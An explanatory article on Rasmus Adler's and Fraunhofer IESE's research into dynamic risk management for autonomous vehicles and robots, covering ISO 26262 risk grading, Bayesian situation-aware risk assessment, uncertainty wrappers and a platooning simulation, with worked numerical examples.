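# Rasmus Adler's work on dynamic risk management for autonomous systems

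## How safety is assured before use, and why autonomy makes this harder

Rasmus Adler is a safety engineer at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. He has worked there since 2006 and now manages the programme on autonomous systems. He and his colleagues develop dynamic risk management (DRM), a way for a robot or vehicle to monitor, assess and control risk while it operates, using current information about its situation.

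DRM is a response to a difficulty in the usual way of making machines safe, in which engineers do nearly all the safety work before a machine enters service. They assess what could go wrong and how bad it would be, build in protection to match, and deliver a product whose safety limits then stay fixed.

### Finding and grading hazards

Safety work on machinery usually starts from the standard ISO 12100. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the order in which it reduces risk. Engineers first try to remove a hazard through design, for instance by avoiding sharp edges or fitting a weaker motor. If that fails, they add a protective mechanism, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down. Last, they use warning signs and instructions for any remaining risk.

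A protective mechanism can itself fail. A light barrier may not trigger when it should, and a shutdown at the wrong moment may cause harm. Functional safety is the discipline that deals with such malfunctions in electronics and software. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles.

The central task under ISO 26262 is the hazard analysis and risk assessment, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) summarizes. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction, then consider each malfunction in different driving scenarios to see where it would endanger someone. They rate each resulting event on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in that scenario. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avert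 the harm.

The sum of the ratings gives the integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the safety function. In cars this is the ASIL (automotive safety integrity level). A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower sums, or a zero on any scale, give no ASIL. For example, a potentially fatal event that nobody could avert, in everyday driving, scores S3 + C3 + E4 = 10 and gets ASIL D. The same event in a rare scenario rated E2 scores 8 and gets ASIL B. Other fields use a SIL (safety integrity level) on the same principle. Tables in the standards list suitable development and testing measures for each level, which engineers have some freedom to combine.

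*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applied this procedure, for the US road safety agency, to a system that steers continuously to keep a car in its lane. The analysts found five vehicle-level hazards, including a steering correction too weak to stop the car leaving its lane. They combined speed, road type, driver manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians into 48 driving scenarios, and gave each hazard the worst grade it received in any of them. The hazards ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D with an engaged driver, but all were ASIL D without one. The analysts assumed the same basic architecture throughout, so the grades rose because there was no longer an engaged driver who could catch the system's mistakes.

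### Where the worst case comes in

Worst-case values built into the safety function itself slow machines down. Taking the worst grade over all scenarios makes development more expensive but does not slow the car down.

Standards such as ISO 3691-4 restrict a driverless warehouse vehicle's maximum speed according to the hazards of the zone it is in, as Fraunhofer's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* explains. As an example with invented figures, suppose a zone has a blind corner where a person can step out 2 metres ahead of the vehicle. The vehicle needs half a second to react and, with a heavy load on a slippery floor, brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At speed v it then stops within 0.5v + v²/4 metres. At 2 metres per second that is 1 + 1 = 2 metres, exactly the distance available, so the engineer sets the zone's limit at 2 metres per second.

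Suppose the same vehicle then enters a straight aisle in the same zone, with 6 metres clear ahead and no side openings. The same formula would permit 4 metres per second, since 2 + 4 = 6, and that still allows for the slippery floor. But the limit is fixed, so the vehicle travels at half the speed it could safely use, even in an empty building. The engineer could not know where people would be, so chose a value that is safe wherever they are. This is a worst-case assumption, a fixed value chosen at design time to be safe in every situation the system may meet.

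According to Reich, Gerber and colleagues (2022), in *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency*, safety concepts for mobile robots either keep robots and people in separate areas or stop the robot when its planned path overlaps a risk area drawn around a worker using a worst-case assumption. At best, these concepts make the robot perform less well than it could, and at worst they make the whole application unfeasible. Adler made a similar complaint about cars in Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023). He said that calculations based on the physics of motion keep the vehicle slow, and that it is hard to assess several risks at once, such as a pedestrian appearing on the left and a cyclist on the right.

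The people who make this argument are also proposing an alternative, which could bias them, but the direction of the effect is hardly in dispute because it follows from the arithmetic. Its size depends on how often the real situation is milder than the assumed one, which varies from site to site and has to be measured.

### What autonomy changes

The difficulty comes from part of the group's own definition of autonomy. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), which Adler co-wrote, adopts a definition by Kagermann and colleagues, under which a system is autonomous if it can independently achieve a predefined goal "in accordance with the demands of the current situation". Adler and Klaes add that it does so without human control or detailed programming.

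Adler distinguished automated from autonomous systems differently in a 2019 Fraunhofer IESE blog post, *Autonomous or merely highly automated*. He called a system automated if people know for sure how it will behave in a specific situation, and autonomous if they are unsure. This definition is slightly odd because it makes autonomy depend on what the observer understands, but it does show why autonomy worries safety engineers, who lose both the operator who used to supervise the machine and the complete program they used to check.

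A robotaxi driving at 50 kilometres an hour may be safe on an empty road but dangerous beside a school crossing, even when every component works correctly. It therefore has to estimate the risk of its current situation to act appropriately. In the abstract of a SafeTRANS talk, *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement* ("artificial morality in dynamic risk management"), Adler says that in older systems engineers either program in what counts as safe or don't need to, because the machine just follows a person's instructions. An autonomous system often meets too many situations for anyone to decide beforehand what is safe in each.

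That makes risk assessment at runtime partly a moral matter, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. One question at *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, a DATE conference session that Adler co-organised, was whether algorithms should determine integrity levels during operation.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points to an implicit assumption in ISO 26262, the car standard, that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. The standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), treats hazards as the result of malfunctions, so it leaves the system's nominal performance out of its scope. But a car can do exactly what its specification requires and still hit someone if the specification omitted something. A companion document, ISO/PAS 21448, covers performance limits and poor situational awareness, though Adler and Klaes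 noted that its text left room for additional measures at higher levels of automation.

### Two problems from the ExamAI project

Adler and Klaes worked out the consequences for machinery in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. They identified two problems.

One reason autonomy makes safety harder to assure is that safety functions now have to act very differently in different situations. An engineer can make a collaborative robot safe by permanently limiting the speed and force of its gripper, but the robot then does less work. A function that slows the gripper only when a person is near avoids much of this loss. Likewise, a mobile robot that steers around a person loses less time than one that makes an emergency stop. But to steer around the person safely, the software has to predict the speed and direction of the person and every other obstacle, and allow for whatever the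 sensors cannot see. These calculations rest on many assumptions about the surroundings, most of them implicit, and engineers must find them all and show that they hold. Even then, the specified behaviour may be wrong in a case nobody foresaw, such as when a robot working in an open yard meets a cyclist.

The other problem is that the standards offered no adequate measures for AI, by which Adler and Klaes mean software that nobody explicitly programmed and that is hard to interpret. The tables in IEC 61508 were written for ordinary programming. Adler and Klaes doubted that new tables for neural networks, with measures as effective as the old ones at each level, could solve this, because nobody has stated how effective the old measures are. The standards contain target failure probabilities, but engineers apply these to random hardware faults and treat every software fault as systematic.

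AI also falls short where the numbers can be compared. A safety function at SIL 4, the strictest level, may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. The paper put the error rate of data-driven models on common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, even after much good practice. These rates are 10 to 10,000 times higher than SIL 4 allows. The comparison is rough, because few functions need SIL 4, a single misclassified image does not necessarily mean that a safety function has failed, and the error rates date from 2022. The lack of a yardstick for software measures is a more lasting objection, since better models would not provide one.

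Standards bodies have since published guidance on AI, though it is too early to consider the problem solved. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers AI inside safety functions, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds AI-specific requirements for road vehicles. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German testing company, announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, not a particular neural network. ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems more generally, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

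Instead of new tables, Adler and Klaes proposed an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Its top-level claim might be that a component always reports correctly whether a worker is in a certain area. The argument supports this claim with reasoning steps, evidence and assumptions. If the component uses an infrared camera, one assumption is that the camera can detect a worker's body heat through whatever they are wearing, so the site may have to restrict what people wear. An assurance case makes such a condition explicit so that an auditor can challenge it, whereas a checklist can obscure it.

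The safety argument for a data-driven model follows a set order. The manufacturer first shows that ordinary software could hardly do the job, then that the design limits the consequences of the model's errors as far as is reasonably practicable. After that, the manufacturer claims that the model's critical failures are as rare as practicable, and rare enough to meet a target. Measurements after deployment can test the claims and expose cases the designers missed.

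Adler and Klaes discussed this with industry, accident insurers and standards experts, and they report the objections. Two auditors may judge the same case differently. Suppliers are reluctant to reveal their intellectual property. People who know both safety engineering and data science are extremely rare, and a checklist can be quicker and cheaper. An assurance case also leaves the warehouse vehicle at 2 metres per second unless the argument can use information that arrives during operation. Adler and Klaes mention research on this, but leave it out of the proposal because many of the solutions were "still in their infancy".

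### Moving part of the work to runtime

DRM's central claim, as Schneider and colleagues state it, is that assurance is hard because of unknowns that engineers cannot resolve during development, but that many of these can be resolved at runtime. For example, the warehouse designer cannot know whether anyone will be near the blind corner at a particular time, but a camera above the corner can provide that information when the time comes.

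Dynamic risk management (DRM) has three parts. Dynamic risk assessment (DRA) estimates how dangerous the current situation and the system's possible actions are. Some versions use Bayesian networks for this. Dynamic capability assessment (DCA) estimates what the system, and any system it cooperates with, can currently do safely. Dynamic risk control (DRC) adjusts behaviour, such as speed or distance, based on both assessments.

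Schneider and colleagues name better performance as the main goal of DRM, with safety as the condition that must hold throughout. DRM may sometimes make machines safer, but the claim is mostly that it can make them more useful without making them less safe. Both the added usefulness and the continued safety have to be proved, and a simulation in which robots finish sooner is evidence of usefulness but provides little evidence of safety.

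DRM still requires work before use. Engineers must analyse the hazards to know which factors to monitor. In the group's scheme for capability assessment, experts write the conditional guarantees in advance and issue them only after a stringent manual check of the safety argument. Schneider and colleagues accept that this takes additional engineering. They also keep a conventional last layer of defence, which is relied on for safety if the more sophisticated layers fail.

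Relying on that last layer limits how much performance the vehicle can gain. In the blind-corner example, if the camera misses a person while the vehicle approaches at 4 metres per second, the vehicle needs 6 metres to stop and has 2. A conventional emergency brake cannot make up the difference, however reliable it is. So either the vehicle stays within what the last layer can handle, and gains only by slowing early and avoiding needless hard stops, or the information that permits the higher speed must be trustworthy enough for safety to depend on it.

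Runtime information can supply the value of a factor that engineers thought of, such as whether a person is near the corner, but it cannot by itself identify a factor they missed. The group's conditional guarantees cover a set of foreseen variants. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety for Autonomous Systems* sets the more ambitious goal of dependable behaviour even in situations that developers had not considered. Adler was more guarded in the abstract of another talk, *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, where he wrote that it was still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all the risks.

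## 2017 to 2021: from safety supervisors to judging the situation

The group's early approach was to leave the main driving software unchanged and add a separate component to check it. In 2017 Patrik Feth, Daniel Schneider and Adler proposed a framework for designing safety supervisors, which monitor a system's normal behaviour and intervene when the risk becomes unacceptable. They wanted to get around the difficulty of verifying an autonomous system thoroughly enough to argue that it is safe, especially if it uses AI. Feth (2020), in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, attributed this difficulty to unforeseen situations in an open environment. A supervisor has a narrower job than the main software because it only has to recognise when the planned way through a junction, for example, is too dangerous, not find the best one.

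The 2017 framework divided a supervisor into parts with interchangeable solutions, so that engineers could compare new solutions with existing ones. Its example was a supervisor based on ISO 22839, a standard for systems that brake a car automatically when it is about to hit the vehicle ahead. This was a modest test, since ordinary cars already had automatic braking. The harder part is deciding what counts as too dangerous. If a supervisor underestimates risk, it intervenes too late, and if it overestimates risk, it keeps stopping the vehicle unnecessarily, which brings back the drawback of worst-case assumptions.

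### Collision metrics

Time-to-collision, a simple measure of danger, is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travels at 16 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10, the gap closes at 6 metres per second and the time-to-collision is 5 seconds. The calculation is quick and needs only positions and speeds, but it assumes that both vehicles keep moving at their current speeds. If both travel at 30 metres per second with 5 metres between them, the gap is not closing and the time-to-collision is infinite, even though the follower could hardly avoid a crash if the leader braked hard.

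*A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture* (Feth, Adler and Schneider, 2018) describes a system built around collision metrics. The assessment is context-aware because it takes account of the vehicle's circumstances, and confidence-disclosing because it indicates how far the vehicle can rely on each result. It is also fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a component fails, which matters when there is no driver to take over.

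Confidence in a risk assessment depends partly on how the software predicts movement. In *Dynamic risk assessment at intersections*, a master's thesis that Feth helped to supervise, Koneti (2018) predicted vehicle movement at a simulated junction in two ways. One method assumes that each vehicle will follow its intended path, which gives a precise prediction but fails if the driver does something else. The other covers the whole area the vehicle could physically reach, including places where almost nobody would drive. Koneti used the group's conditional guarantees, called conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), to determine at runtime whether the system could assess risk at a given level of confidence.

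A second source that works differently helps keep the risk assessment going when a sensor fails. Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate a risk metric from camera images, as a separate channel beside radar or lidar. However, a network trained this way also learns any flaws in the metric.

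Schneider and colleagues argued that Feth's metrics had to work in many different situations and so left out details specific to each one. The metrics ignored road structure, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the way road users react to each other. For example, a car approaching a red light will probably brake, but a metric based only on movement doesn't reflect this until the braking starts.

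The alternative is to assume that everyone will behave in the worst possible way, which can be absurd. Fraunhofer IESE describes a shuttle bus project with Hitachi in which the worst case was a pedestrian who might suddenly move as fast as an Olympic gold medallist. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* attributes vehicles being unavailable too often to over-conservative assumptions about people's behaviour.

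### SINADRA

In *SINADRA* (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed judging risk more as a human driver does, using knowledge of the surroundings. The method estimates what another road user is about to do from the features that the earlier metrics ignored. Mario Trapp had been working towards something similar in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (Weiss and Trapp, 2019), which proposed that a system should assess its own safety and optimise its performance while running.

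SINADRA makes its estimates with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means a direct influence. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. For example, an arrow might run from the colour of a traffic light to whether the car ahead will brake, with one probability of braking for red and another for green. If a camera reports the colour with some uncertainty, the software weights the two probabilities by how likely each colour is.

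A network also needs far fewer probabilities than a full list of combinations, and Fraunhofer mentions this compactness when describing the research. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, but 40 probabilities are enough if each variable depends directly on at most two others.

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the method into open-source software. The software first identifies the class of situation, such as following another car. A Bayesian network then estimates the probability of each action the other road user might take. The software uses these probabilities to generate a distribution of possible paths, from which it rates the risk. The team tried it in the driving simulator CARLA on the risk that a car in front will brake. The trial showed that the steps work together as a program,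 but a single example in a simulator is little evidence that the probabilities would be right on a road.

#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a pedestrian on the pavement. A pedestrian facing the road steps out with probability 0.3, and one walking along it with probability 0.02. If the pedestrian steps out, the probability of a collision at the vehicle's current speed is 0.1. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that every collision causes the same harm, so only the probabilities matter.

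| What the vehicle assumes | Probability of stepping out | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: the pedestrian will step out | 1 | 0.1 |
| The pedestrian is facing the road | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| The pedestrian is walking along the road | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 90% certain that the pedestrian is walking along the road, otherwise facing it | 0.048 | 0.0048 |

The last row comes from weighting the two possibilities: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048, and 0.048 × 0.1 = 0.0048. The result is more than double the risk when the reading is certain, but about a twentieth of the worst case. Over 60% of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the reading is wrong. The reading would have to be more than 99% certain to bring the figure within 10% of 0.002, so much of the benefit depends on how well the vehicle perceives people, a problem the group worked on next.

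The vehicle can then act on the estimate. If slowing down cut the probability of a collision after a step-out from 0.1 to 0.01, the risk from the pedestrian facing the road would fall from 0.03 to 0.003. The vehicle might slow for that pedestrian and keep its speed past the one walking along. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a motion controller that uses SINADRA's probabilities directly to keep the chance of violating a safety constraint below a chosen limit. An emergency braking assistant deals with any violation that still occurs.

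Real probabilities would have to be much smaller, because at 0.002 per pedestrian, a vehicle would hit two people for every thousand it passed. But small probabilities are hard to establish. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 100,000 people step out in some situation, engineers would need to watch about 300,000 people in that situation without seeing anyone step out.

#### Building and checking the network

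At design time, engineers choose the features to observe, decide how the situation could develop from them, and choose a measure for rating the result. The probabilities can come from experts, recorded data or both. Reich and Trapp outlined a process for building and assuring networks for different operational design domains (the conditions in which a system is supposed to work). Schneider and colleagues report that later work traced the networks back to the safety analysis made during development, so that an engineer can see which hazard a variable relates to. They say the work to connect the networks to a formal model of the operational design domain is still at an early stage.

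A year before SINADRA, Leite, Schneider and Adler (2019) used a Bayesian network to assess risk at runtime in *Dynamic Risk Assessment Enabling Automated Interventions for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their system monitored patients who could give themselves painkillers through a pump and so risked an overdose. The network estimated risk from the patient's condition and how well the connected devices could detect and respond to a problem. If someone replaced a heart rate sensor with one of a different integrity level, the estimate accounted for that too.

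Leite Júnior (2021), in *A Dynamic Risk Assessment Approach For Cooperative Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed this into a full method. Medical experts defined five classes for grading the readings, and each combination of devices, such as a pulse oximeter, a respiration monitor or both, had its own network. A sensitivity analysis showed which inputs affected the result most. Such an analysis can expose a badly chosen probability, but not an influence missing from the network. With guidance from medical experts, Leite Júnior tested the method in simulations of patients having lung, heart, hip and knee surgery.

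### ReSonAte, a separate approach

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University (2021) approached the same task through the vehicle's own defences. *ReSonAte* starts from bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers use to show how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers might stop it. It multiplies the rate at which the threat occurs by the probability that each barrier fails under present conditions. In an invented example, an obstacle appears once an hour, the main driving software fails to avoid it one time in 100, and emergency braking then fails one time in 10, which gives 0.001 collisions an hour. If rain raises the braking failure rate to three in 10, the result rises to 0.003.

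In 600 simulated drives, the risk estimates correlated strongly with collisions. Each calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average, excluding the time needed by the monitors that supply its inputs, so speed need not prevent risk assessment at runtime. The multiplication assumes that barriers fail independently. A hidden fault that disabled both the driving software and the emergency brake would make the true risk much higher than the estimate.

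### Artificial morality

A collision probability doesn't determine whether the vehicle should accept the risk. Adler addressed this question in a 2021 keynote, *Artificial Morality in Dynamic Risk Management for Autonomous Systems*, at a workshop in the DREAMS series on DRM. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *EDCC 2024*, the talk drew on machine ethics and the ethics of risk, and linked SINADRA to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is a set of formal driving rules that includes a formula for the safe distance to the vehicle ahead.

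In the abstract of his SafeTRANS talk on the same subject, Adler argues that a system's artificial morality includes how it chooses measures to reduce risks, balances risks against each other, and reaches an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit. He distinguishes this from trolley dilemmas, in which a vehicle that cannot avoid killing someone has to choose whom. Such dilemmas are very rare, while a vehicle balances small risks all the time, such as when it decides how much room to leave a cyclist.

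In another example with invented figures, a vehicle passes between a pedestrian on its left and a cyclist on its right. In the middle of the lane, the probability of a collision is 0.002 with the pedestrian and 0.010 with the cyclist. Moving left changes these to 0.004 and 0.005. The total falls from 0.012 to 0.009, but the pedestrian's risk doubles for the cyclist's benefit. A rule that minimises total risk favours the move, whereas a rule against raising anyone's risk for someone else's sake forbids it. Better sensing or prediction cannot settle which rule to use. Slowing down might protect both the pedestrian and the cyclist, but it would delay the passengers.

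Adler's main claim holds even if "morality" is the wrong word for a vehicle applying a rule that people gave it. Someone still has to choose a rule that covers situations nobody examined individually, and the people who choose it remain responsible. A fixed speed limit also reflects a choice about acceptable risk, but the public can read it, whereas weights inside a controller are much harder to inspect. Adler calls for research into how to engineer this morality so that it agrees with individual and social values.

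### Whether a system may set its own integrity levels

The 2021 session at the DATE conference, which Adler chaired with Peter Liggesmeyer of Fraunhofer IESE and Richard Hawkins of the University of York, raised the same problem in terms of safety standards. DATE's *Friday Interactive Day of the Special Initiative on Autonomous Systems Design* explains that international standards define risk either as a combination of the probability and severity of harm or as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Integrity levels such as the ASIL come from the first definition. Because DRA estimates both probability and severity during operation, the organisers asked whether algorithms should also set integrity levels during operation.

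There is a good case for letting requirements vary with the situation. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* that a rear-end collision does less harm at very low speed. Engineers could therefore write two safety goals with different integrity levels, one for low speed and one for higher speeds. Schneider and colleagues add that a system could tolerate some faults instead of stopping, as long as the risk they pose is low.

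In the same paper, Groß and colleagues quote a warning from ISO 26262 that a detailed list of situations must not cause an "inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". A potentially fatal event that nobody could avert, for example, gets ASIL D in everyday driving but only ASIL B in a rare scenario. An engineer could divide everyday driving into hundreds of narrow situations, such as a left-hand bend in light rain at dusk. Each might be rare enough for ASIL B, although the car would be no safer. Software at runtime could divide situations even more finely, until each moment counted as a unique situation and nothing needed an integrity level.

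A runtime algorithm could avoid this problem by always using the highest exposure rating. Exposure belongs in a design-time calculation, such as the one in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which combines how often a scenario occurs with the probabilities of hazardous behaviour and of a collision. Once the vehicle is in the scenario, its rarity no longer reduces the risk. With exposure fixed at E4, only lower severity or better controllability could reduce the level. A slow collision rated S1 + C3 + E4 = 8 would properly get ASIL B. But a fatal event in a rare scenario, which gets ASIL B at design time, would get ASIL D at runtime. Brakes developed to ASIL B would not meet that stricter standard, so the vehicle would have to slow down or avoid the scenario.

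Warg, Johansson and colleagues, working outside the group, identified another weakness of exposure for automated driving in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020). ISO 26262 treats exposure as a given, but an automated vehicle's own decisions affect which situations it meets. If it always leaves plenty of room, it rarely needs to brake hard. Engineers would be arguing in a circle if they used this caution to justify a low exposure rating, and then used the low rating to justify less rigorous development of the software that makes the vehicle cautious. Warg and colleagues also note that how often it snows or pedestrians cross varies with time and place, so a vehicle should be able to use current data.

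Warg and colleagues keep the standard of acceptable risk fixed and let the vehicle's behaviour vary. Before release, the developers set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from minor damage to death. They then sort every possible incident into types and give each type a share of these limits as a safety goal. The vehicle may use any tactics that keep it within the limits. This would prevent an algorithm from relaxing the standard, but Warg and colleagues leave open what the limits should be, and developers would still have to prove that the vehicle meets them.

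An algorithm that lowers an integrity level also needs at least the integrity of the level it removes. If it wrongly decides that a situation is harmless, the vehicle may rely on a function that engineers developed less rigorously than the real danger requires. A speed sensor developed to ASIL D could meet this condition and switch between the two safety goals for rear-end collisions. Meeting it would be much harder with a Bayesian network that infers a pedestrian's intentions from camera images, and Schneider and colleagues themselves expect that parts of DRM may lack safety integrity.

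## 2021 to 2022: uncertain perception and the first measured gains

DRM depends on information about the present situation, much of which comes from models trained on data. Such a model can output a wrong value even when every component works. For example, a model might estimate the lorry ahead's grip on the road as a friction coefficient, which is about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.14 on ice. If the model outputs 0.7 when the true value is 0.8, the vehicle behind overestimates the lorry's stopping distance and follows too closely. If the output is too high, the vehicle only leaves a larger gap than it needs.

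To use the estimate safely, the vehicle needs a measure of how likely the estimate is to be wrong in the dangerous direction at that moment. An error rate averaged over all weather is a poor guide, because the model may do much worse in heavy rain.

### Uncertainty wrappers

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed software that surrounds an existing model and adds an uncertainty estimate to each output. The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so engineers do not have to change the model or understand its inner workings. Michael Kläs also wrote about assurance cases with Adler, under the spelling Klaes.

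Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe three sources of uncertainty. Model fit concerns the model's own limitations, and input quality concerns factors such as rain or a dirty lens. Scope compliance concerns whether the vehicle is using the model in the conditions it was built for, which a wrapper might check by comparing GPS coordinates with the intended area.

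For input quality, engineers choose factors that people can understand, such as rain or the distance to a pedestrian. A decision tree uses these factors to sort cases into groups with similar error rates. Engineers then count the errors in each group on new data that represent the intended conditions. A small sample can contain few errors by chance, so the wrapper outputs an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. If a group has 1,000 test cases and no errors, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.3%.

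No representative data exist outside the intended scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the output is always wrong there. If the error rate within scope is at most 1% and the vehicle has a 2% chance of being out of scope, the combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.

The group defines uncertainty as the complement of certainty. Certainty is a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, justifiable at a given confidence level from what is currently known. Groß and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from the probability of failure: a failure probability of 100% means the output is definitely wrong, while an uncertainty of 100% means nobody knows whether it is. A new model with no test data would have an uncertainty of 100% even if it worked perfectly.

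Decision trees have sharp boundaries, so their uncertainty estimates can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. These jumps could matter for control, because a vehicle that switches to a worst-case value whenever uncertainty crosses a threshold may suddenly need several more metres of space. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on pedestrian detection in a driving simulator. All five softened the jumps, and random forests, which average many trees, gave the most promising estimates. But all five were harder to interpret than a single tree and took more computation.

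The amount of data required is a more serious difficulty, as it is for SINADRA's small probabilities. Showing an uncertainty of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3 million error-free test cases in each group.

### Four ways to handle an uncertain value

Groß, Adler and their colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE and Bosch examined how a vehicle should use estimates of perception uncertainty. They derived four design patterns from two choices. The first is whether the perception software passes on a single value with its uncertainty, or a distribution that gives the uncertainty of every possible value. The second is whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed or depends on the situation.

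An uncertainty supervisor receives a single value and replaces it with a worst-case default if its uncertainty is above the threshold. For the lorry, this default is the highest friction it could encounter. A safety margin selector receives a distribution and picks a value cautious enough to meet the threshold, moving gradually towards the worst case as the estimate becomes less certain. The adaptive version of each pattern changes the threshold according to the situation, for example when a driver is supervising.

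Suppose the best estimate of friction is 0.64 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04. The software that feeds the supervisors adds a margin and passes on 0.82, and the chance that the true friction exceeds this value is 3.4 in a million. Suppose also that a driver is currently supervising, which only the adaptive patterns take into account.

| Pattern | Input | Accepted uncertainty | Friction passed on |
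|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | 0.82, with its uncertainty | 1 in a million | 1.10 (worst case) |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 0.82, with its uncertainty | 10 in a million | 0.82 |
| Safety margin selector | Full distribution | 1 in a million | 0.83 |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | Full distribution | 10 in a million | 0.81 |

The fixed supervisor discards a useful estimate that narrowly misses the threshold, while the fixed selector meets the same threshold by raising the value by 0.01.

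### The safe distance formula

Groß and colleagues tested the patterns on a vehicle following another in a platoon. They used the formula for the safe distance d from the RSS driving rules:

d = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

- vt is the distance the follower covers at speed v during its reaction time t, before it starts to brake.
- at²/2 is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates at its maximum rate a during that time.
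- (v + at)²/(2b) is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, where b is the weakest braking the calculation allows for.
- w²/(2c) is the leader's braking distance from speed w, where c is the hardest it could brake.

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The leader's braking c is the lower of the limits set by its brakes and its grip. The grip limit is the friction coefficient times 9.81 metres per second squared.

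For example, if both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, the follower reacts in 0.1 seconds, a is 2 and b is 6.4, the follower needs 33.9 metres to stop. With a friction of 0.8, the leader needs 25.5 metres, so the safe distance is 8.4 metres. If the model underestimates the friction as 0.7, the leader's calculated stopping distance rises to 29.1 metres and the follower keeps a gap of only 4.8 metres. With the worst-case friction of 1.1, the gap is 15.4 metres, nearly twice what is needed.

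Inputs other than friction can also be wrong. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) pointed out that RSS needs physical data about both vehicles and the road, and that variability and uncertainty in this data make it harder to prove that safety is guaranteed.

### The platooning simulation

In the simulation, both vehicles travelled at the same speed, between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour. A driver supervised half the time. The accepted uncertainty was 10⁻⁵ with supervision and 10⁻⁶ without.

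The authors assumed 300 days a year of dry weather, 100 of light rain, 60 of snow and 5 of heavy or freezing rain. These add up to 465 days, so they make sense only as relative weights. They used matching friction coefficients of 0.8, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.14, and filled in intermediate values. The standard deviation of the friction estimate ranged from 0.02 on a perfect road to 0.075 on ice.

| Method | Mean safe distance, 0.1 s reaction | Mean safe distance, 0.8 s reaction |
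|---|---|---|
| Worst-case friction | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Uncertainty estimated once, at design time | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern cut the mean distance by about 29% at the short reaction time and 13% at the long one. The reduction is 4.3 metres in both cases, because friction affects only the leader's braking distance, which does not depend on the follower's reaction time. The longer reaction time adds 18.7 metres to the distance in every row, so the same reduction is a smaller percentage.

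Groß and colleagues suggest that the 13% reduction could increase road capacity by about the same amount under optimal conditions. Their estimate leaves out the length of the vehicles. If each lorry is 16 metres long, the road space per lorry falls from 49.4 to 45.0 metres, and capacity rises by just under 10%.

Most of the gain comes from using a distribution. The safety margin selector saves 4.03 metres with a fixed threshold, and adapting the threshold saves only another 0.27. On these figures, engineers could get 94% of the benefit without letting a vehicle accept more uncertainty in less risky situations, the idea emphasized in the paper's conclusion. They could then largely avoid the dispute about letting software relax its own safety requirements.

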